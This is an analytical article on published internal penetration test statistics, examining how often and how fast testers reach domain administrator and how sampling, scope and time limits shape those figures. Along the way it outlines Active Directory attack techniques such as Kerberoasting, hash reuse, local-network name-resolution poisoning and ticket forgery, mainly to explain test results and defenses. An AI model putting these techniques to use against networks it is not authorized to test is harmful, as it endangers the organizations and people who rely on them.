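# How often and how fast internal penetration tests reach domain administrator

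## What an internal penetration test is and how it becomes a statistic

An internal penetration test is an authorized attack on an organization's computer network that starts from inside it. The organization hires a security firm, lets the firm's testers connect, and asks them to find out how far an intruder or a disloyal employee could get. The usual goal is to become domain administrator, which means holding an account with full control over the computers and user accounts that the organization manages together. Some security firms publish their combined results every year or so. The headline figure is normally the domain compromise rate, which is the share of tests, or of organizations, in which the testers reached domain administrator or equivalent control. Firms have published rates as low as 19% and as high as 100%. The rates vary partly because networks differ, but firms also use different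 rules for setting up a test and deciding whether it counts, and these rules alone can change the figure greatly.

### Why one account opens nearly everything

Most organizations run their networks on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, computers and permissions. It is the most common system for checking identities and permissions on corporate networks, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), a guide co-written with five other government agencies. A domain is a group of accounts and computers that administrators manage together in Active Directory, and a server called the domain controller checks logins for all of them. Employees can log in once and then open shared folders, mail and business software. The same central management lets a domain administrator control every account and computer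 in the domain, and often reach connected cloud services too. Hardly any organizations wall off data from their own administrators, though they could in principle, because such a network is nearly impossible to build, according to *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019), the American security firm Rapid7's yearly account of its tests.

Attackers work toward a domain administrator account through less privileged ones. These include user accounts, which belong to people, and service accounts, which belong to programs that have to log in by themselves, such as backup or antivirus software. Service accounts often have high privileges. For each account, Windows stores a password hash, a scrambled value calculated from the password. The calculation can't be reversed, but an attacker who steals a hash can run millions of likely passwords through the same calculation and look for a match. Some Windows login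 methods also accept the hash in place of the password, so the attacker may not need to guess the password at all.

Attackers can also exploit Kerberos, Active Directory's main login protocol. A Kerberos ticket is an encrypted proof of identity that a user's computer presents to a service. Any user in the domain may request a ticket for any service account, and the domain controller encrypts part of it with the hash of that account's password. An attacker with any domain account can therefore collect tickets and guess the passwords on a separate machine, where the organization's security tools can't detect the guessing. Testers call this Kerberoasting. At one company in Positive Technologies' *Internal pentests results* (2020), which covers tests from 2019, the testers collected about 4,000 such tickets and recovered 25 passwords of privileged accounts. The government guide recommends letting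 Active Directory set 120-character service account passwords and change them automatically, and giving those accounts as few privileges as possible.

Finally, computers hold the credentials of people who have logged in to them. One of Rapid7's testers, working at a system of eight hospitals, found an unused X-ray machine running an outdated version of Windows. A domain administrator had once logged in to it. The tester recovered that administrator's password from the machine's memory and used it to take control of the whole network. Organizations can prevent this by never letting their most powerful accounts log in to ordinary machines. In most successful tests, the testers similarly obtain one credential, use it to reach another computer, find a better credential there, and repeat until they hold a domain administrator's. This sequence is called an attack chain, and each action that yields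 data or privileges needed for the next is called a step.

### The internal test and its relatives

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from the US standards institute NIST (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) separates tests by where they start. In an external test, testers try to break in from outside the organization's defenses, usually from the internet. In an internal test, they start behind those defenses and play a trusted insider or an attacker who has already broken through. An internal test therefore skips the step of getting inside, which a real attacker may fail to do. In Rapid7's 2019 data, testers who started outside reached the internal network only 21% of the time. A domain compromise rate from internal tests therefore describes what happens once an attacker is inside, not the chance that an attack from the internet succeeds.

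A red team exercise covers both stages, but the organization's normal detection and response stay switched on and the testers try to remain unnoticed. They may combine deceiving employees with external and internal attacks. In its 2020 edition, Rapid7 compared an ordinary network test to a 150-point car inspection and a red team exercise to a crash test. In an ordinary internal test, the testers may usually carry on after the defenders catch them, whereas a real intruder might lose access. Rapid7's 2019 survey found that detection and response played a part in only about half (52%) of engagements that involved a network compromise. Where they did, defenders noticed the testers about 53% of the time at some point after the testers had gained internal access. The published totals therefore include some successes that an alert security team could have cut short, but they do not show how many.

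In an automated penetration test, software chooses and carries out the attack steps on a live network. A live network is one that people use for their work, unlike a cyber range, which engineers build for practice and deliberately fill with weaknesses. Breach and attack simulation is similar, but its software replays known attack actions to see whether the defenses block or record them. In 2020, Rapid7 said the field had not yet worked out how to fully automate the testing of security controls. In 2025, one vendor was drawing statistics from more than 50,000 automated tests.

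### Where the tester starts

Some internal tests begin much closer to the goal than others. In about 88% of cases in Rapid7's 2019 survey, the client gave the testers limited network access, usually through a standard laptop on the office network, by cable or wireless, but rarely gave them domain credentials. In the other cases, the client wanted the testers to break in first. They did this by tricking an employee into running a program, following someone through a door and finding a live network socket, exploiting a weakness on the internet side, or making their own device pass for one that the network already accepted. By 2020, Rapid7 also listed remote access over a VPN, an encrypted connection from outside, as a normal way to begin.

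Other testers start with more access. Scarfone and colleagues describe internal testers who are normally given a general user's access, and sometimes a system administrator's. Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm, had its testers act as either an employee with typical privileges or a random visitor. PwC's *Pentest story* recounts a test that began with no domain credentials and still ended in full control of the domain. Starting without credentials adds work, because a tester with a user account can request service tickets straight away, while one with only a network connection must first capture or guess somebody's login. Positive Technologies combined the results from its two starting positions. This does not affect its 2019 success rate, because its testers succeeded everywhere that year, but it could well affect the average time and number of steps.

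### Who publishes the figures

Five firms supply most of the statistics, and all of them sell something that a worrying result makes more attractive.

- Positive Technologies sells security products and services and describes itself in its annual report for 2025, *Годовой отчет*, as a leading developer of them.
- Rapid7 sells penetration tests as well as software for finding weaknesses and detecting attacks.
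- Picus sells breach and attack simulation and automated penetration testing, and Picus Security (2025) reported on more than 160 million simulated attacks in live environments.
- Horizon3 sells NodeZero, software that runs penetration tests without a human operator.
- Vonahi sells vPenTest, the automated testing service behind the 50,000 tests in Vonahi Security's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings Report for 2025* (2025).

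A firm may use its test statistics to promote a product. Rapid7 (2020), for example, listed the three weaknesses its testers found most often on internal networks in a post about how its product InsightVM could help. A firm also chooses which numbers to publish, and a high success rate makes its testers look good and alarms its customers, though this is no reason to think the numbers were invented.

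### From one engagement to a percentage

Suppose an insurance company orders an internal test. Before it starts, the company and the testing firm agree on a goal, the systems in scope, and what the testers must not do. Positive Technologies aims by default for the highest privileges available, but 47% of the organizations in its *Results of penetration tests in 2022* set specific goals, and Rapid7 notes that not every engagement aims at domain administrator. If the insurer only wants to know whether someone could reach its claims database, the testers may get there in two days without controlling the domain. A publisher could leave that test out of the calculation or record it as a failure to reach domain administrator, which would lower the rate.

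Rules against certain techniques also lower the success rate, or at least lengthen the route. When a Windows computer cannot find a server's address, it may query every machine on the local network and accept the first reply, so an attacker can reply and capture a login attempt. Switching off the old protocols that work this way prevents the attack. Positive Technologies found insecure protocols of this kind at 94% of the companies where it analyzed network traffic in 2019, but its testers rarely attacked them because this might disrupt the client's work. The same technique was the second most common finding in Rapid7's internal tests in 2020. Two firms testing identical networks could therefore take different routes because one avoids a technique that the other uses routinely.

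The agreement also sets the time box, which is the number of hours or days the client pays for. Rapid7's engagements averaged about 80 contracted hours in 2019, and the 2020 edition gives a range of 35 to 150. If the testers would have needed three weeks to reach domain administrator on the insurer's network, a two-week test records that they didn't reach it. Scarfone and colleagues point out that real attackers can take whatever time they need.

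The reported success rate depends on how "full control" is defined, because large organizations often have several linked domains. In its 2019 data, Positive Technologies gained full control at 100% of the companies, but its testers also became administrator of the whole linked group at only 22%. Under the stricter definition, the same tests would have given a rate of 22%, although some of the companies may have had no linked domains to take.

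How the result gets written down matters as well. Rapid7's testers filled in what Beardsley (2018), in *Under the Hoodie 2018*, called a long-running exit survey, and for the 2019 edition the firm wrote a new survey of 94 questions. Whether a tester held domain administrator is a plain fact, so I would not expect much error there; 

the weak point is missing answers. Testers skip questions, and Rapid7 calculates many of its percentages only from the engagements with a response. Its 2019 figure for time spent on planning, for example, rests on 42 of 180 engagements. The questions themselves can also tilt a result. Until 2019 the survey did not ask whether detecting the testers was part of the exercise at all, and Rapid7 conceded that its earlier figures on how often testers escaped notice were somewhat inflated.

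The insurer's test may still be left out of the published total. Positive Technologies includes only clients who allow it to use their anonymized data, and outsiders can't tell whether the clients who refuse have better or worse networks. It then selects from the tests it is allowed to use. For the 2019 data it kept "only the most informative projects", 23 of them. For 2022, and again in its *Pentesting results for 2023*, it kept tests with a broad scope and no significant restrictions on the testers. That rule is sensible for a firm that wants to know what an unhindered attacker could do, but it raises the rate. For example, if a hypothetical firm's testers succeed in all 30 of its unrestricted internal tests and in 4 of its 10 restricted ones, the firm can truthfully publish 100% for the unrestricted tests or 85% for all 40. Rapid7 describes no such filter for its own surveys.

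The mix of clients differs too. Positive Technologies describes its 2021–2022 sample as dozens of Russian companies, 57% of which ranked among the country's largest by sales. About 54% of Rapid7's clients in 2019 were smaller organizations, with no more than 1,000 machines and other assets in scope. Positive Technologies has cautioned that its findings do not necessarily reflect the state of other companies, and Rapid7 noted in 2020 that its data came from a single provider.

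The last step is to divide, and the choice of denominator can affect the result more than all the earlier steps. A firm may count tests, clients or attack chains. Rapid7's 180 engagements in 2019 covered 160 clients, while Positive Technologies reported the results of its 53 tests from 2021–2022 as percentages of 30 organizations. With numbers this small, a single result can noticeably change the percentage. One failure among the 23 projects of 2019 would have lowered the rate from 100% to 96%.

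Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie* (2018) is the clearest example of how the rate for the same set of tests depends on whether external ones are counted. PYMNTS's *Simulated Cyberattacks Reveal Corporate Passwords Are Weak, Internal Threats Are Strong* reported that testers captured administrative control in 28% of all its tests and 67% of the internal ones. Dark Reading's *New Report Shows Pen Testers Usually Win* instead gave 67% as the rate for tests that had such control in scope, which is not quite the same group. The arithmetic fits the first description. The Rapid7 report covered 268 engagements, of which 59% were external. If testers gained control in 67% of the remaining 41% and in almost none of the external tests, they succeeded in about 27% of all engagements, close to the published 28%.

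## How often human testers gain full control

Testers who start inside a company's network usually end up controlling it. In totals that three security firms published for tests from 2017 to 2023, the share of internal tests in which human testers gained full control ranged from about two-thirds to 100%. Rapid7's figures for 2018 are the most detailed. Its testers gained full control in 57 of 85 internal tests (67%), compared with 11 of 157 external tests (7%) and 6 of 9 tests that combined the two.

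Positive Technologies has the highest rate, 100% in every period. The third firm, Solar, also tests Russian companies. Its testers reached the agreed goal, usually control of the domain, in 70% of internal projects in 2023, according to *Ключевые уязвимости информационных систем российских компаний* (2024), a report on weaknesses in Russian companies' systems.

| Firm and period of tests | Rate | Denominator | 95% range | Starting position |
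|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, Sept 2017 to June 2018 | 67% | 85 internal tests | 57–76% | Connection to the office network or Wi-Fi |
| Rapid7, Sept 2018 to May 2019 | 76% | about 65 internal tests | 64–85% | Usually a laptop on the network, rarely with domain credentials |
| Positive Technologies, 2019 | 100% | 23 internal projects | 88% or more | An employee's typical privileges, or a visitor's |
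| Positive Technologies, July 2021 to June 2022 | 100% | about 28 organizations | 90% or more | Connection to the internal network |
| Positive Technologies, 2023 | 100% | about 16 internal projects | 83% or more | Connection to the internal network |
| Solar, 2023 | 70% (goal reached) | about 20 internal projects | 48–85% | Access from the client, or through a successful external test |

The denominators marked "about" are estimates. For 2019, 36% of Rapid7's 180 engagements were mainly internal, or roughly 65. Positive Technologies gave totals that include external tests (53 tests at 30 organizations for 2021–22, and 28 projects of all kinds for 2023), but its percentages narrow down the internal number. Its internal results for 2023 include shares of 6%, 38%, 50% and 81%, and 16 is the only denominator up to 28 that can produce all four. The same reasoning gives 28 organizations for 2021–22.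 Solar's percentages for its internal projects and their networks are all multiples of five, which fits 20 projects best.

Rapid7's 2020 edition does not state a domain compromise rate. Of its 206 engagements, 27%, or about 55, were internal. Testers obtained both administrator access and sensitive data in 31 internal compromises. If all 31 belong to those 55 tests, the rate was at least 56%. It was probably higher, since some testers may not have answered the question and others may have had administrator access without collecting data.

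### What such small samples can establish

The 95% range in the table contains the underlying success rates that fit each result reasonably well. It treats a firm's tests as a random sample from a larger group of similar networks. For Rapid7 and Solar, the range is a Wilson interval, a standard formula for percentages from small samples. If testers succeed in a share p of n tests, and z is 1.96, its two limits are:

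(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 57 successes in 85 tests, this gives 66.3% plus or minus 9.8 percentage points, or about 57% to 76%. The range for Rapid7's 2019 tests overlaps with most of that. The rise from 67% to 76% could therefore be due to chance, and Rapid7 also switched to a new questionnaire between the two editions. The figures don't show that company networks became easier to take over in those years.

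Positive Technologies succeeded in all 23 of its 2019 tests, but that does not establish that testers would gain full control of every comparable network. If the true success rate is r, the probability of n successes in a row is rⁿ. With r at 88% and n at 23, this is about 5%, so by the usual 5% standard the 2019 results rule out true rates below about 88%. Adding the later periods gives about 67 successes without a failure and raises the lower limit to about 96%. The real limit is probably somewhat lower, because some organizations may appear in more than one period and their results would not be independent.

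Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the firms, however. If Positive Technologies' testers had the success rate Rapid7 recorded in 2018, their chance of gaining full control in 23 tests in a row would be about 1 in 10,000. At Rapid7's 2019 rate, it would be about 1 in 550.

These calculations only deal with luck, not with a firm's choice of which tests to publish.

### Where Rapid7's testers fell short

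Rapid7's failed internal tests are more informative than its successful ones, because Positive Technologies' data include no internal failures. In Rapid7's 2018 data, testers captured at least one username and password in 73 of the 85 internal tests but gained full control of the network in only 57. In at least 16 tests, then, they had a login but couldn't use it to gain full control. In 12 others, they captured no login.

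Rapid7 wrote that network segmentation, which divides a network into parts and limits the connections between them, frustrated its testers more than any other defense. A tester may steal the password of a powerful account in one part but have no route to the computers where it would be useful. The tester then has to look for another way in, starting almost from the beginning. Rapid7 did not publish a reason for each of the 28 failures, so the number caused by segmentation is unknown.

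The firm also reported that testers exploited at least one software vulnerability in 96% of internal tests. I put less weight on that number because it comes from a chart with 178 internal responses for only 85 internal tests. Testers could evidently record several vulnerabilities for one test, so the 96% is a share of responses, not of tests.

Some of the 57 successes nearly failed. At one energy or utility company, most employees logged in with smart cards and had long, random passwords. The tester, Ted Raffle, found only six machines that still used the old protocols for asking the local network where a server is. Through them he captured one user's password hash, which he couldn't crack. But one server in the domain accepted connections without checking a digital signature, so he could reuse the captured login there. That server held the hash of a local administrator password that worked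 on nearly half of the machines he was testing, and one of those machines still had a domain administrator's hash in memory.

The company could have stopped this route by requiring signatures on every machine or by giving each machine its own local administrator password, though Raffle might have found another way. The network appeared well defended, but a single server allowed the testers to compromise it. In a domain compromise rate, this company counts the same as one with weak passwords everywhere.

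Dark Reading's *Penetration Test Data Shows Risk to Domain Admin Credentials* (2019) treated Rapid7's 76% as the chance that criminals with a foothold could gain domain administrator access, which goes further than the data support. Many of the testers could continue after the defenders noticed them, which makes 76% too high as an estimate for criminals, but some testers were working toward a different goal, which makes it too low.

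### Why Positive Technologies reports 100%

The firms' reports support two explanations for the gap. Positive Technologies leaves out restricted tests, and Rapid7 counts tests that had other goals. Differences in time, skill and clients may matter just as much, but nobody has published the data needed to tell.

Solar's results count against the clients' nationality as the explanation for Positive Technologies' high success rate. Positive Technologies describes its clients as large Russian companies, whose networks might be easier to take over than those of an American firm's clients. But both firms tested Russian organizations in 2023, and Positive Technologies succeeded in all of about 16 internal projects while Solar succeeded in about 14 of 20. If the two had the same underlying success rate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

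Solar's 70% is close to a domain compromise rate, but not exactly one, because control of the domain was the main goal in 90% of the internal projects, or about 18 of 20. The testers must have succeeded in 12 to 14 of those 18, depending on the results of the other two. That is 67% to 78%, almost exactly Rapid7's range. Two firms in the same country can therefore differ as much as two firms in different countries.

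The gap is even wider when testers start outside the network. Positive Technologies reached the internal network in 96% of its external projects in 2023, compared with 41% for Solar. Rapid7's figure for 2019 was 21%. A better starting position inside the network is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Positive Technologies' testers sometimes begin internal tests with an ordinary employee's privileges, which Rapid7's testers rarely receive, but this doesn't help them get in from outside.

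Part of the external difference comes from what clients ask the firms to test. Over 70% of the web applications in Rapid7's 2019 tests ran outside the client's own data center. A tester who broke into one of them could often read private data but had no path to the client's internal network. Fewer than 3% of the tests focused on web applications ended in control of the whole site. Positive Technologies, by contrast, includes only projects whose scope it considers broad enough for an objective assessment.

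#### Leaving tests out

Positive Technologies' filter for its two later reports doesn't depend directly on whether the testers succeed, because the client normally sets the scope and any restrictions before the work begins.

The selection rule for 2019 is harder to assess. Positive Technologies kept only the projects it found most informative, which it said would make the results more representative. But a project may look informative because the testers got far. A test in which they tried weak passwords for a week and found nothing adds less to a report about common weaknesses. The rule as worded would have allowed the firm to drop such tests for this reason, but there is no evidence that it did.

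Positive Technologies' 2019 rate would fall from 100% to about 76% if the firm had left out seven internal tests in which its testers failed, since including them would give 23 successes in 30 tests, or 77%. If its testers succeeded in half of the tests it left out, it would need to have excluded about 21, nearly as many as the 23 it kept. Either number is possible for a large testing business. The firm did not report how many tests it excluded, so selection could account for all of the gap or only a little of it.

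One of Solar's external projects shows how much a restriction can affect the result. The client first set its firewalls to let the testers' traffic through. The testers took over several machines at the edge of the network, and Solar rated the protection as low. The client then removed the exception and the testers tried again. All the weaknesses remained, but the firewalls now blocked access to many of them, and Solar raised its rating to medium. Whether a firm reports a project like this as a successful attack could therefore depend on which half it publishes.

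Solar also filters its projects, leaving out several external tests because the clients had too few systems on the internet to attack. This raises its external success rate, since a company with almost nothing exposed is hard to break into. Solar describes no similar filter for internal tests, which may be one reason its internal rate is lower than Positive Technologies'.

#### Testing for something else

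Internal engagements in Rapid7's 2019 data typically aimed at sensitive data, but not all of them aimed at domain administrator access. Testers obtained sensitive data in 87% of engagements and compromised the domain in 76%, so about 11% seem to have ended with sensitive data but without domain administrator access. If none of the testers in that 11% were trying to gain domain administrator access, excluding those engagements would raise the domain compromise rate to about 85%.

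That narrows the gap with Positive Technologies by more than a third. In the remaining 13% or so of tests, Rapid7's testers gained neither control of the domain nor any sensitive data, and a different goal explains those results less easily. Rapid7 estimated that existing defenses stopped its testers 15% to 20% of the time.

Positive Technologies gained full control more often than Rapid7 but reached confidential information less often. In its internal tests of 2021–22, it controlled the domain at every organization but could reach confidential information at only 68% of them. Rapid7's equivalent figure is 87%. The firms may define confidential information differently, but I think the main reason is that their testers have different aims. Positive Technologies seeks the highest privileges by default and looks for particular information when the client asks. Rapid7's testers look for the data,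 and domain administrator access is often the easiest way to get it.

Testers may still take the domain when they have another goal. Nearly half of the organizations in Positive Technologies' 2021–22 sample set specific goals, and the firm still reported full control at all of them. Solar's testers needed the domain to reach additional targets such as accounting systems and industrial equipment. In one project, however, they obtained administrator rights on several machines and a range of sensitive data without needing a domain administrator's account.

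Controlling the domain also does not guarantee that testers can do everything the client fears. Positive Technologies asks some clients to name events that would seriously harm their business, such as the theft of a certain sum or the shutdown of an important system. Its testers showed that 89% of these events were possible in 2021–22 and 90% in 2023. These are percentages of events rather than tests, so they aren't directly comparable with Rapid7's 87%.

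Positive Technologies, at least, seems unlikely to have reached 100% by defining control loosely. At 93% of organizations in 2021–22, its testers copied the account data that domain controllers use to protect Kerberos tickets. An intruder with this data could forge a ticket for any user until administrators changed the account's password twice. In 2023, the testers took over 31 domains in about 16 internal projects.

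#### Time, skill and clients

Short engagements could explain some of Rapid7's failures. In 2018, 71% of its engagements lasted one week. Positive Technologies' testers took an average of five days in 2021–22 to get from the internal network to full control, so a one-week limit would probably have cut some of those attacks short. Rapid7's success rate was also higher in 2019, when the average engagement had grown to about two weeks.

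Neither comparison is strong evidence. The rise in Rapid7's rate may be chance, and Positive Technologies does not publish how much time its clients buy. Rapid7 also argued in 2018 that a skilled tester can find most critical weaknesses within a week, and that additional time yields much less. If this is right, more time would have changed the result of only a few of its 28 failed tests.

The testers' skill may differ as well. One rough measure is how often they use zero-days, which are weaknesses the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Rapid7 reported one case in its 268 engagements of 2018, and it was incidental to the result. Positive Technologies' testers discovered two zero-days in their 2019 tests and 16 in their 2023 external tests, although they ran far fewer projects.

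Most internal tests don't require exceptional skill. In 2019, Positive Technologies found a route to full control simple enough for a poorly skilled attacker at 61% of the companies it tested. Skill would matter more at the other 39%, where a weaker team could fail often enough to end up with a rate like Rapid7's. This is conjecture, because no one has had teams from both firms test the same networks.

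The clients are the hardest factor to judge. Positive Technologies tests more very large companies than Rapid7 does, but it is unclear whether those should be easier or harder to take over. Rapid7 pointed out that large networks have more forgotten machines and weak passwords, but that large organizations also tend to have bigger budgets and more experienced security staff. In Rapid7's 2018 data, testers went undetected in similar shares of engagements at large and small organizations (57% and 63%). At Positive Technologies, the share of clients from a ranking of Russia's 600 largest companies fell from 57% in 2021–22 to 39% in 2023, while the domain compromise rate stayed at 100%.

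The firms also grade their clients' security. In its internal tests of 2021–22, Positive Technologies rated protection as low at 96% of organizations and below average at the other 4%. In 2023, Solar rated protection as low on only 55% of its clients' internal networks and high on 15%. This difference doesn't establish that Positive Technologies had weaker clients, because both firms base their grades partly on how the attack went, so a team that succeeds more often will also give lower grades.

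Clients who have been tested before may be harder to compromise. In 2021–22, the one organization that kept Positive Technologies' testers out of its internal network had undergone several earlier tests and worked hard to fix the faults they exposed. Solar's experience suggests that fixing the faults matters more than having been tested. Its testers often return to a client and find weaknesses they had already reported, and in one external project they got into a machine with login details from the previous test. If Rapid7's clients test more regularly and fix more of what testers find, this could explain much of its lower rate. None of the firms separates first-time clients from returning ones in its domain compromise rate.

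### Newer and non-commercial figures

The most recent rates in the table are from 2023, but Positive Technologies still claims a perfect record. On an undated page, its offensive security department, PT SWARM, states that its experts breach the outer defenses of 90% of clients in external tests and then gain the highest domain privileges at all of those clients. Unlike the rates for internal tests, this 100% excludes the 10% of clients whose outer defenses held. Those clients may well have better internal networks too, so the claim does not show that the testers would have succeeded at every client if they had started inside.

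Other Russian firms have continued to publish. Solar's results for 2024 draw on more than 200 projects, according to the Russian website ec-rs.ru, and identify outdated software and weak passwords in more than 60% of the networks that Solar tested from outside. *Анализ ландшафта угроз кибербезопасности 2024*, a yearly threat report by the Russian incident-response team Jet CSIRT, has a chapter on penetration testing. These Solar figures don't include a domain compromise rate, so the trend after 2023 remains an open question.

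All of these rates come from companies that sell security testing, so a non-commercial comparison would be useful. The natural place to look is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which publishes yearly analyses of its own Risk and Vulnerability Assessments. Before using them, readers would need to check what the agency's "success rate" counts. If it is the share of attempts in which a particular technique worked, it can't be used as a domain compromise rate, because a technique could work in half of all attempts whether the testers went on to control every network or none.

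## How long it takes

Human testers who start inside a company's network usually need three to five days to gain full control of it. On a few networks they needed only hours or minutes. These times come from Positive Technologies, whose testers succeeded in every internal project the firm published. The table separates the time for the internal phase from the time its testers needed to get in from the internet.

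| Period of tests | Internal projects | Time from inside to full control | Fastest | Time to get in from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23 | Usually about three days, at most five | 10 minutes | Internal tests only |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | about 28 | Five days on average | 1 hour | 5 days 4 hours on average, 1 hour at the fastest |
| 2023 | about 16 | One to seven days, apart from the fastest | 6.5 hours | 10 days on average, the first day at the earliest |

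In 2021–22, Positive Technologies needed about five days to get in and another five to gain full control. That total of about ten days is easy to confuse with the 2023 figure of ten days, which covers only getting in. At one organization in 2021–22, the testers captured a domain administrator's account while still working from outside, so the internal phase there may have taken no time.

In 2021–22, testers took nine or ten days on average (the report gives both figures) to prove that an attacker could cause one of the harmful events that clients name. They needed six days to show that they could disrupt a government organization's information system, and less than a month to show that they could steal money from a financial institution.

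The testers seem to have been slower in 2021–22 than in 2019. In 2019, no network took them more than five days. In 2021–22, the average was five days, and since one network took only an hour, others must have taken longer. The networks may have been better protected, but between the two reports the firm also changed its rule for choosing projects.

Positive Technologies gives no average for the internal phase in 2023, but it could be anywhere from about 1.3 days (if 14 of the 15 slower projects took one day and the other took seven) to about 6.2 days (if 14 took seven days and the other took one). The testers could therefore have been much faster than in 2021–22 or somewhat slower.

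### What the clock includes

Positive Technologies does not say whether a "day" means a working day or a full 24 hours. Its figure of five days and four hours equals 44 hours if a day is eight hours, and 124 hours if a day is 24. Comparing its figures with an intruder's elapsed hours could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly three. The 6.5 hours from 2023 are less ambiguous because they fit into one working day.

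The starting point is unclear too. Positive Technologies timed its fastest 2023 result "from the start of the internal pentest", which could mean when the contract began or when the testers first connected.

The difference can be large. In one hospital test, a Rapid7 tester spent a day or two trying standard methods against the wireless network, which was designed to admit only devices with a digital certificate. He then noticed that the staff's pagers connected with an ordinary username and password, captured their login near the intensive care unit in about 15 minutes, and easily cracked the password. Once on the internal network, he took it over through an unused X-ray machine. The failed attempts would count if the clock started when he arrived, but not if it started when he got onto the internal network.

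Once inside, testers spend much of their time scanning for machines and services and using software to map which accounts can control which computers. Positive Technologies' testers collected data about machines and vulnerable software in 36% of their internal attacks in 2021–22.

Testers also spend time waiting. To capture a login, a tester has to wait until a computer sends one. A tester who controls a machine may have to wait for an administrator to log in to it. A test that starts on a Friday afternoon could lose a whole weekend this way.

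Some of the work can run overnight without the testers. Positive Technologies' testers recovered user passwords by guessing in almost every project in 2019, and a separate machine can do much of that guessing. This may add a day to the elapsed time but hardly anything to the testers' working hours. In one of Rapid7's external tests, the team ran a program overnight to collect data from the memory of three unpatched web servers, and by morning it had collected usernames and passwords.

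Locking an account after a few wrong passwords can slow an attack without stopping it, because testers have to guess more slowly. Rapid7 examined 130 engagements of all kinds in 2018. Lockouts slowed the testers in 16% of them and were absent or had no effect in 77%.

Testers may also have to pause to talk to the client. In one external test, a Rapid7 tester almost immediately broke into a website that held medical records. He stopped, called the client, and spent the next couple of days helping the developers repair the site. A similar pause in an internal test could add days to the recorded time. Positive Technologies' totals do not separate pauses from time spent on the attack.

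The number of testers also matters. A published time of three days could mean that one tester did three days of work or that two testers did six days of work between them.

### Records, averages and unfinished tests

The fastest time is a record, and records depend on the number of attempts. Suppose that 2% of networks are so badly protected that testers can take them over within an hour. The chance that n tests include at least one such network is:

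1 − 0.98ⁿ

This comes to 28% for 16 tests, 43% for 28 and 87% for 100. A firm that publishes more tests will therefore tend to report a faster record time, even if its testers are no more skilled than other firms' and its clients' networks are just as secure.

Positive Technologies' fastest time rose from 10 minutes to one hour and then to 6.5 hours, but this is only weak evidence that networks became harder to take over. If nothing had changed, the fastest of all 67 or so tests would have had a 23/67 chance of falling in 2019, and the fastest of the other 44 would have had a 28/44 chance of falling in 2021–22. The product of the two is about 22%, which is the probability that the fastest times would come in this order by chance.

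An average over many tests depends less on any single network, but it usually leaves out the tests that never succeeded. Suppose a firm runs ten five-day tests, and seven reach domain administrator, after 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 days, while three run out of time. The mean of the seven successes is about 2.4 days. The firm could truthfully advertise this as its average time to domain administrator, yet only four of its ten tests got there within 2.4 days.

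The median over all ten tests is a better guide. With the tests ranked from fastest to slowest and the three unfinished ones placed last, the fifth took 3 days and the sixth took 4, so the median is 3.5 days. It would be the same however much longer the unfinished tests had needed, because they would still rank last. The extra time would raise the mean over all ten, which is at least 3.15 days, its value if all three had succeeded just as time ran out.

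A shorter time limit makes the same testers look faster:

| Time limit | Successes out of ten | Mean time of the successes | Median over all ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | 0.8 days | More than 1 day |
| 2 days | 4 | 1.1 days | More than 2 days |
| 3 days | 5 | 1.5 days | More than 3 days |
| 5 days | 7 | 2.4 days | 3.5 days |

With a one-day limit instead of a five-day limit, the firm would appear almost three times as fast but would succeed less than half as often. An average time to full control is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate and the time limit.

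In practice, the limit differs from client to client. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a study before it ends, and the standard method they use, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, would also work for penetration tests. It tracks the share of tests that have not yet succeeded. Each time a test succeeds, the method multiplies that share by:

1 − d/n

Here n is the number of tests still running just before that moment, and d is the number that succeed then. Suppose one of the three unsuccessful tests in the example had a limit of two days instead of five. By the end of the second day, four tests have succeeded, so the share without success is 60%. Five tests are still running, and one succeeds on day 3. The share falls to 60% × 4/5, or 48%, so the median is 3 days instead of 3.5. The method assumes that the networks with short limits are no harder to take over than the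 rest. To use it, a firm would need to record how long each test ran and when, if ever, it succeeded.

Positive Technologies' average of five days may be too low for its clients as a whole. The firm reports no unfinished internal tests, but it leaves out projects with significant restrictions. A tight time limit could count as one, in which case the average may exclude tests that ran out of time.

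### How much time clients buy

In 2018, most of Rapid7's clients paid for one week of testing. In 2019, tests averaged about 80 hours, or two working weeks. A few ran to several hundred hours and raised the average, so the typical test was probably shorter.

These figures are the time allotted for testing, not the time testers took to gain full control. Testers also use part of the contracted time to research the client's domains and systems beforehand and to document what they find, so a one-week contract may leave only three or four days for attacking.

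The time boxes do, however, put a rough upper limit on how long Rapid7's successful tests took. Its testers succeeded in about two-thirds of internal tests in 2018 and rarely had more than two weeks for one. The median time over all those tests, including the failures, was therefore almost certainly under two weeks and may have been under one. Positive Technologies' three to five days is consistent with this, so the two firms' testers could be equally fast despite their different success rates.

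Rapid7 defended limiting tests to about a week by comparing them with ordinary attacks from the internet, most of which are automated scans that look for a few known weaknesses and last seconds or minutes. The firm conceded that a week-long test is a poor imitation of an intruder who stays in a network for months.

The time limit also affects how testers work. Rapid7 says very slow scans are almost impossible to detect, but testers with only a week don't have time for them. They give up stealth to save time, so an intruder who put secrecy first could take much longer to follow the same route. Positive Technologies also describes continuous testing, which runs for a year in several stages, long enough that a time limit would rarely decide the result.

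### How fast criminals move

Security firms that investigate real break-ins report times in minutes and hours. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a yearly report by the British security firm Sophos, gives a median of 3.4 hours between an attacker's first access and an attempt to compromise Active Directory. The report draws on 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. The American firm CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it reports an average of 29 minutes and a fastest time of 27 seconds.

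Neither figure measures how long criminals need to gain full control. A breakout comes early in an attack, and the second system may be just another employee's laptop. An attempt on Active Directory is closer to full control, but it can fail. News in the Channel's *Sophos Research*, covering the previous year's figure, described the attempts as "often successful", which doesn't specify the success rate.

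Al Bawaba's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026) uses even looser wording, giving 3.4 hours as the time attackers need "to get to the AD server". Ordinary computers contact that server whenever someone logs in to the domain, so an attacker can reach it without controlling it.

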